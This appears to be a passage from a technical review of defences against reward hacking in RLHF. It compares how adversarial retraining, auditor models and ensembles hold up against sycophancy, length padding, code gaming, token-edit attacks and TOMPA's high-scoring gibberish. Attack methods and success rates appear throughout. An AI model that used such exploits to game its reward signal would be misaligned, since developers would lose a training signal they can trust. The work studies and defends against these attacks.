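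Pathmanathan and Huang used their variants without human labels because of the cost, but they suggest having people label them in practice. A developer could have people check a random sample of each kind of exploit and drop any kind with many wrong labels. Tamber and colleagues have safer labels because they don't train on masked-model swaps, which they acknowledge may sometimes be valid changes.

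### Discounting suspect rewards with a detector

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and train a second model to recognise exploits, an approach Beigi and colleagues call Adversarial Reward Auditing. The second model, the Auditor, is the detector that their Hacker policy learns to evade. It is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters that takes the reward model's internal features as input and outputs A, the estimated probability that a response is genuine. It learns from the Hacker's responses and from preferred responses in the original data, which serve as genuine examples.

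Not every high-scoring Hacker response is an exploit, so this method has a labelling problem too. Beigi and colleagues filter the Hacker's responses with the score

S = (1 − C) · G

G is the response's score margin over the preferred response, divided by the preferred response's margin over the rejected one. C measures whether, in the model's feature space, the response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0, the rejected one 1.0 and the Hacker's 3.5, so G is 1.5. If C is 0.9, S is 0.15, because the response seems to be better in the usual way. If C is 0.2, S is 1.2, and the response looks suspicious.

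They judged the filter by the Auditor's AUC, the probability that it rates a random genuine response above a random exploit (0.5 is chance). The average AUC over three kinds of exploit was 0.74 without a filter, 0.78 using G alone and 0.82 using S. Labels checked against task-specific measures gave 0.80. It's surprising that an automatic filter did slightly better than verified labels. S may select more informative examples, or the difference may be noise.

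During RLHF, the policy receives the discounted reward

r(x, y) · A^γ

Beigi and colleagues set γ to 2 for sycophancy and length and to 3 for code gaming. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. The formula works only for positive scores. If an exploit scores −4 and A is 0.2, the discount raises its reward to −0.16. Their example scores of about 0.9 suggest a scale from 0 to 1, but ordinary reward models often give negative scores, which would need rescaling first.

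The Auditor transfers well between sycophancy and length exploits, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but poorly between code gaming and either of those, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62. On the kind of exploit it was trained on, its AUC was 0.79 to 0.84. The effect on policies follows a similar pattern. The second row of the table comes from Beigi and colleagues' main experiment on Llama-2-7B, where the starting rates match those in the transfer experiment.

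| Training of the policy | Sycophancy rate | Response length | Code gaming rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| PPO with drift penalty, no Auditor | 57.6% | 271 | 47.9% |
| Auditor trained on sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Auditor trained on length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Auditor trained on code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

The fall in code gaming is not evidence that an Auditor trained on sycophancy recognised cheating in code. The rate fell from 61.3% to 48.2% with the Auditor, which Beigi and colleagues describe as weaker but still meaningful transfer. However, those runs also had a drift penalty, and the penalty alone lowered the rate to 47.9%. The transfer between sycophancy and length is much more convincing, since both rates fell far below their levels with the penalty alone.

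In the same study, the Auditor reduced exploits more than retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses did. Beigi and colleagues argue that this is because retraining is a one-time fix, whereas the Auditor checks every response during RLHF. However, they freeze the Auditor before RLHF begins, so a policy could learn to get around it too. The Auditor's advantage may come from having only one task, or from training against a Hacker that kept adapting to it. The method can also miss exploits that resemble preferred responses in feature space or that arise from faults in the preference data.

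### Retraining the members of an ensemble

These experiments all retrained or monitored a single reward model. The implications for an ensemble are inferred from their results and some arithmetic, rather than from experiments on ensembles.

The number of members that need retraining depends on the aggregation rule. In the earlier example, three members score the shared exploit 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and the good response 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. Suppose retraining lowers a member's score for the exploit to −1.0 and doesn't change its score for the good response.

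| Members retrained | Mean | Minimum | Mean less standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| The third | 1.03 | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| All three | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Good response, for comparison | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Retraining one member blocks the exploit when the ensemble combines scores by taking the minimum or applying the standard deviation penalty, but falls just short when it takes the mean. Retraining only one member takes the least compute and leaves the other members' errors unchanged. But the ensemble then depends on that member to reject the exploit, so an attacker only has to find a version that fools that member again.

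Retraining every member on the same exploits removes this dependence but may make their errors more alike. They would all learn from the same wrong labels and could adopt the same crude rule, such as penalising any text without punctuation. They would also learn nothing about exploits that the search missed. Adv-RM adds a further risk if the comparison model is a member, because each new pair pulls the target's score towards that member's. Beigi and colleagues already attribute the exploits that Adv-RM misses to biases in shared training data.

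The loss of diversity can outweigh the improvement in each member. If five members each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average error is 0.44. If retraining cuts each member's variance to 0.8 but raises the correlation to 0.5, the variance of the average rises to 0.48, so the average is slightly less accurate even though every member has improved.

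A compromise is to train each member on only some of the exploits. With 1,000 exploits and five members, assigning each exploit to two members gives every member 400 new pairs. If the ensemble uses its members' minimum score, an attacker would then have to fool both of the members that learned to reject a given exploit. An ensemble that uses the mean may need to assign each exploit to more members. The developer can also vary the training data by running a separate search for each member's exploits and pairing them with different ordinary answers.

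Whichever option the developer chooses, the retrained members' scores need rescaling before the ensemble combines them. The correlation between the members' errors is also worth measuring before and after retraining, on confirmed exploits that none of them trained on. If the correlation rises sharply, assigning each exploit to fewer members may protect the ensemble better than training every member on every exploit.

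## Checking whether retraining closed the gaps

Retraining changes a reward model's scores everywhere, including on responses nobody has examined. A developer therefore needs evidence that the new model is harder to fool in general. The table lists four checks, starting with the weakest.

| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescore the old exploits | The model learned its new training data | Close variants may still work |
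| Run the same attack afresh | That search no longer finds exploits at that budget | Other searches may |
| Run different attacks | The repair extends beyond the exploits used in training | Exploits that none of the searches can reach |
| Train a policy on the repaired model | The intended use now does less damage | Longer runs, lower drift penalties, other policies |

Policy training is the last check because the repair is meant to prevent damage there. It is a milder search than a deliberate attack, so the different attacks are still needed even if the policy run goes well.

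### Old exploits and repeated attacks

A reward model trained on 1,000 exploits should score those exploits low, so rescoring them mostly confirms that training ran properly. The check is more informative if the developer keeps some exploits out of training. Suppose a search finds 700 responses without punctuation and 500 that repeat the prompt. The developer can hold back 100 of each to test whether the model has learned the two patterns. Holding back all 500 repetitions instead tests whether training on one weakness helps with another, which is closer to the situation with undiscovered exploits.

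Bukharin and colleagues ran a new Adv-RM attack after each round of retraining, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. The attack's success rate fell with each round, and they stopped after two because the attack no longer worked. Two rounds also produced the best policies, and further rounds offered little gain.

This result covers one attacker, with one starting model, one reward formula and one way of measuring disagreement. Any search finds only some of a reward model's exploits. Retraining uses those exploits, and repeating the search then tests for more of the same kind. The success rate can therefore fall to zero while exploits that the search doesn't reach remain.

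Tamber and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models with a strong penalty on one kind of edit, then attacked them with three kinds of edit.

| Attack | Ordinary model | Trained on random edits | Trained on HotFlip swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edits | 93.3% | 29.7% | 30.3% |
| HotFlip | 95.3% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Masked-model swaps | 99.3% | 95.0% | 89.7% |

The model retrained on random edits resists 70% of random-edit attacks, but masked-model swaps, which need the same access to the model's scores, still succeed 95% of the time. An auditor who repeated only the random edits would miss this weakness.

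### Attacks that the training did not use

The next table gives the full comparison at medium strength, the setting with the lowest loss on ordinary development data. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the average number of edit steps, with failed attacks counted as 512 steps. The combined recipe uses every method in the table except paraphrases.

| Training | Random edits | HotFlip | Masked-model swaps | Sentence insertion |
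| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
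| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on random edits or HotFlip swaps helped most against the matching attack and less against the other. Neither helped much against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that weakness, and it also slowed all three editing attacks more than perturbing the embeddings did. Training on paraphrases helped least.

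Masked-model swaps are the only attack here that no training method imitated, so they are the best test of whether the combined repair generalises. Their success rate fell by only 2.3 points, or seven attempts out of 300, while the rates for random edits and HotFlip each fell by more than 30 points. Still, successful masked-model swaps took, on average, about one and a half times as many steps as before, compared with about twice as many for random edits and HotFlip.

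The 97% figure may overstate the remaining weakness, because some swaps are valid changes and nobody judged the edited responses. The same caution applies to another test by Tamber and colleagues, in which a single masked-model swap still often raised a response's score after combined training.

After retraining, the success rate of sentence insertion fell from 2.33% to 0.03%, or from about 466 successes in 20,000 altered responses to about 6. The test sentences were new to the model but came from the same two collections as the training sentences. The result therefore provides little evidence about other insertions, such as an advertisement or an instruction addressed to the reward model.

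The combined model is the most robust overall at medium strength, but a model trained more strongly on HotFlip swaps alone did better against all three editing attacks, which succeeded 30.3%, 42.0% and 89.7% of the time. Sentence insertion still succeeded against the HotFlip-trained model 1.04% of the time. Combining methods at medium strength therefore protects against a wider range of attacks but gives somewhat less protection against editing attacks. Stronger combined training might offer both benefits, but Tamber and colleagues publish attack results only for the medium-strength version.

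Retraining can also make some attacks more successful. Perturbing the embeddings at the weak and strong settings raised the success rate of sentence insertion to about 4%, although the medium setting lowered it slightly. This uneven pattern may partly reflect variation between training runs. In the same study, rerankers, which score documents for relevance to a query, became somewhat easier to fool with random edits after training on inserted sentences. The check should therefore include attacks that seem unrelated to the retraining.

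### REFORM's four rewrites

Pathmanathan and Huang tested their retrained models on changes they specified in advance. Llama 3 70B rewrote the preferred response in each test pair in one of four ways: padding it with unnecessary text, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. They measured the fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy. If a model ranks 64% of the original pairs correctly and 56% of the rewritten ones, the drop is 12.5%.

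The test used reward models built from Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. On average, accuracy dropped less with REFORM than with either ordinary training or RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other prompts. RRM needed a training set eight times the original size here, while REFORM's was only 10% larger than the original.

The exception was capitalisation, where REFORM did slightly worse. This is surprising because one of the training variants Pathmanathan and Huang print is a refusal full of stray capitals. Perhaps training on capitals scattered through misspelled words does little to help the model handle whole words in capitals.

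A more important limitation for an auditor is that the test alters only preferred responses. It measures whether good answers keep their scores, but not whether bad ones score too highly. Retraining could even make exploits easier to find, because a reward model trained to score misspelled refusals highly may also give higher scores to other misspelled responses. An auditor could test this by applying the same rewrites to the rejected responses and counting how many then outscore the preferred ones.

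Pathmanathan and Huang also consider whether policies trained on such a model would start to write garbled text. They argue that this won't happen as long as the base policy doesn't write that way, because the drift penalty keeps the trained policy close to the base policy, and best-of-n selects only from the base policy's answers. This argument is reasonable for those uses, but it doesn't apply when someone edits responses directly. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that REFORM makes a reward model universally robust, since no search through text could generate every possible failure.

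### Later attacks on a repaired model

TOMPA, the attack that trains a policy to write high-scoring gibberish, would be a demanding test of any repair. A limited literature search found no published test of TOMPA or any other later attack against an adversarially trained reward model, though it could have missed one. Zhang and colleagues tested TOMPA on two reward models with no known adversarial training and left defences, including training on TOMPA's examples, to future work.

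The existing repairs haven't been tested against each other's attacks either. Tamber and colleagues point out that the Adv-RM study didn't test its retrained models against standard attacks, but they didn't train an Adv-RM attacker against their own combined model.

There is little basis for predicting how TOMPA would do. Adv-RM's exploits are mostly readable, and the altered copies in the combined recipe are each one step from a real response. TOMPA's text resembles neither. One example for the Llama target, a reply to a request for a five-sentence story, repeats programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule". It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. A model that has learned to penalise small corruptions might score such text low, or what it learned might not apply.

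The experiment should use different token permutations for training and testing. Zhang and colleagues used the same random seed for the permutation in both of their permutation experiments. A reward model retrained on the resulting gibberish could learn to reject a few repeated strings, and a new attacker with the same permutation might fail for that reason alone. Testing against an attacker with a new permutation, trained until its average score stops rising, would show whether the reward model had learned anything more general.

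### Training a policy on the repaired model

Bukharin and colleagues trained policies against reward models from Adv-RM and compared them with policies trained on an ordinary reward model, an RRM model and two ensembles. One ensemble used the mean of its members' scores. The other subtracted a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from the mean, and the researchers tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0.

In the gold-model setting, with three random seeds, Adv-RM's policies did at least as well as every alternative. Their gold reward declined little with further training, and their responses didn't become much longer. Their peak gold reward was only slightly higher than with ordinary training.

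The second setting used human preference data, and two language models and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward served as judges. The policy trained with Adv-RM stayed better than its starting model for two to three times as many steps as the policy trained on an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable with Adv-RM than with RRM or either ensemble, although RRM also performed well. A developer could use Adv-RM and RRM together.

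A longer safe period is more useful when the developer lacks frequent, reliable evaluations, because it reduces the risk of training past the peak unnoticed. With such evaluations, the developer can stop an ordinary run near its peak and lose very little.

The comparison is between one retrained model and ensembles of ordinary models. It suggests that retraining can protect better than averaging or a disagreement penalty, but it doesn't show how an ensemble of retrained models would perform.

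Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies on ordinary and repaired reward models. They then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, showing it each pair in both orders. The table gives the results for the policies trained on repaired models.

| Drift penalty β | Strength of the repair | Wins | Ties | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | Medium | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
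| 0.01 | Strong | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| 0.02 | Medium | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| 0.02 | Strong | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

The repaired models' policies won about 52% of non-tied comparisons at the lower penalty and 54% at the higher one. On the judge's scale from −2 to 2, their average leads were 0.07 and 0.10, respectively. These leads are statistically significant but small.

Greater accuracy could explain part of the advantage, since the medium repair also made the 8-billion-parameter reward model better at ranking ordinary answers. The strong repair left accuracy almost unchanged yet produced policies about as good as the medium repair's, which favours robustness as the explanation. However, the published attack results are for the 3-billion-parameter models, so nobody has shown how robust these larger ones are.

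Policies trained against the repaired reward models also drifted less from the starting model. This is consistent with less exploitation, but a reward model that gives smaller gains for unusual text would also reduce drift, even if those gains were legitimate.

The runs probably didn't go far enough for serious overoptimisation, so they test the repair only lightly. If training against the ordinary reward model had badly damaged its policy, the repair should have helped most at the lower penalty, where the policy is freer to drift, but the lead was slightly smaller there. The ordinary model's policy also still beat the untrained starting model at that penalty, by 55.5% to 39.2%. A longer run with several evaluations along the way, like the ones for Adv-RM, would be a more demanding test.

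Pathmanathan and Huang report that REFORM's reward models produced policies as good as or slightly better than the originals under best-of-16, PPO and direct preference optimisation (which trains the policy on preference pairs). The PPO runs used early stopping, so they don't show what happens under prolonged optimisation. The comparison used Gemini's harmfulness ratings, which gave the best score to complete refusals, so a policy could also score better by refusing more harmless requests.

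### Compute and ordinary accuracy

Adv-RM's two rounds take 672 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF, but that total includes only two attackers. Confirming that the final model resists the attack requires a third, which would bring the total to 864. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 32 GPU-hours to train, so 672 GPU-hours would be enough for 15 ensemble members and one policy run, not counting the extra compute needed to score every response 15 times.

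The combined recipe from Tamber and colleagues needs no attacker. Training a 3-billion-parameter reward model takes about 36 H100 GPU-hours, and testing it with HotFlip takes about 24 more, so a developer should plan compute time for both.

The next table shows how retraining affected ordinary accuracy. Anthropic HH and PKU BeaverTails are preference datasets that emphasize harmful requests, and PPE is a benchmark that includes human preferences.

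| Repair | Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adv-RM, 8 billion parameters | RewardBench, overall | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| | Chat | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| | Hard chat | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| | Safety | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| | Reasoning | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| REFORM, 7 billion | Anthropic HH | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| | PKU BeaverTails | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Combined, 3 billion | RewardBench 2 | 65.3% | 65.1% |
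| | PPE | 61.3% | 60.7% |
| Combined, 8 billion | RewardBench 2 | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| | PPE | 63.4% | 64.2% |

None of these repairs did much damage. REFORM's larger loss is about nine of 512 test pairs. Adv-RM improved overall but dropped slightly on chat and safety, and those drops could be due to chance. Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so the benchmark isn't an independent test here.

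Ordinary accuracy is also nearly useless for detecting whether retraining made a model harder to fool. Combined training cut the success rate of random edits against the 3-billion-parameter model from 93.3% to 62.7%, but the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by only 0.2 points.

### Signs of a false repair

The clearest sign that retraining hasn't closed the gaps is a success rate that falls only for the attacks used in training. A developer can check for this by setting one attack aside before retraining and never training on its exploits. If the success rate falls by 60 percentage points for the other attacks and by 2 for the reserved one, the model has mostly learned to recognise the attacks it trained on.

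A small search budget can hide the same problem. In the retriever experiment, a larger budget raised the success rate against the trained model from 9% to 78%. A developer can check for this by plotting the success rate against the number of search steps. If the rate is still climbing when the search ends, the final figure depends on the budget as much as on the model.

Errors that the judge shares with the reward model are harder to notice, and retraining makes them matter more. Suppose an attack on the original model finds 100 bad responses with high scores, and the judge labels 80 of them bad. Those 80 become training data. The retrained model gives that kind of response low scores, so a new attack finds 100 more like the other 20. The judge labels them all acceptable, and the measured success rate falls from 80% to zero even though all 100 are bad responses with high scores. Having people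 read some of the new high-scoring responses that the judge accepted would expose this, as would using a second judge from a different model family.

A retrained model may also have learned a crude rule, such as rejecting anything unpunctuated, which blocks the attack but penalises good answers written in the same style. The developer can test for this with pairs in which the better answer has the feature the attack used, such as a correct answer without punctuation and a wrong one with perfect punctuation. If the ordinary model ranks most of these pairs correctly and the retrained one doesn't, retraining has introduced a new error.
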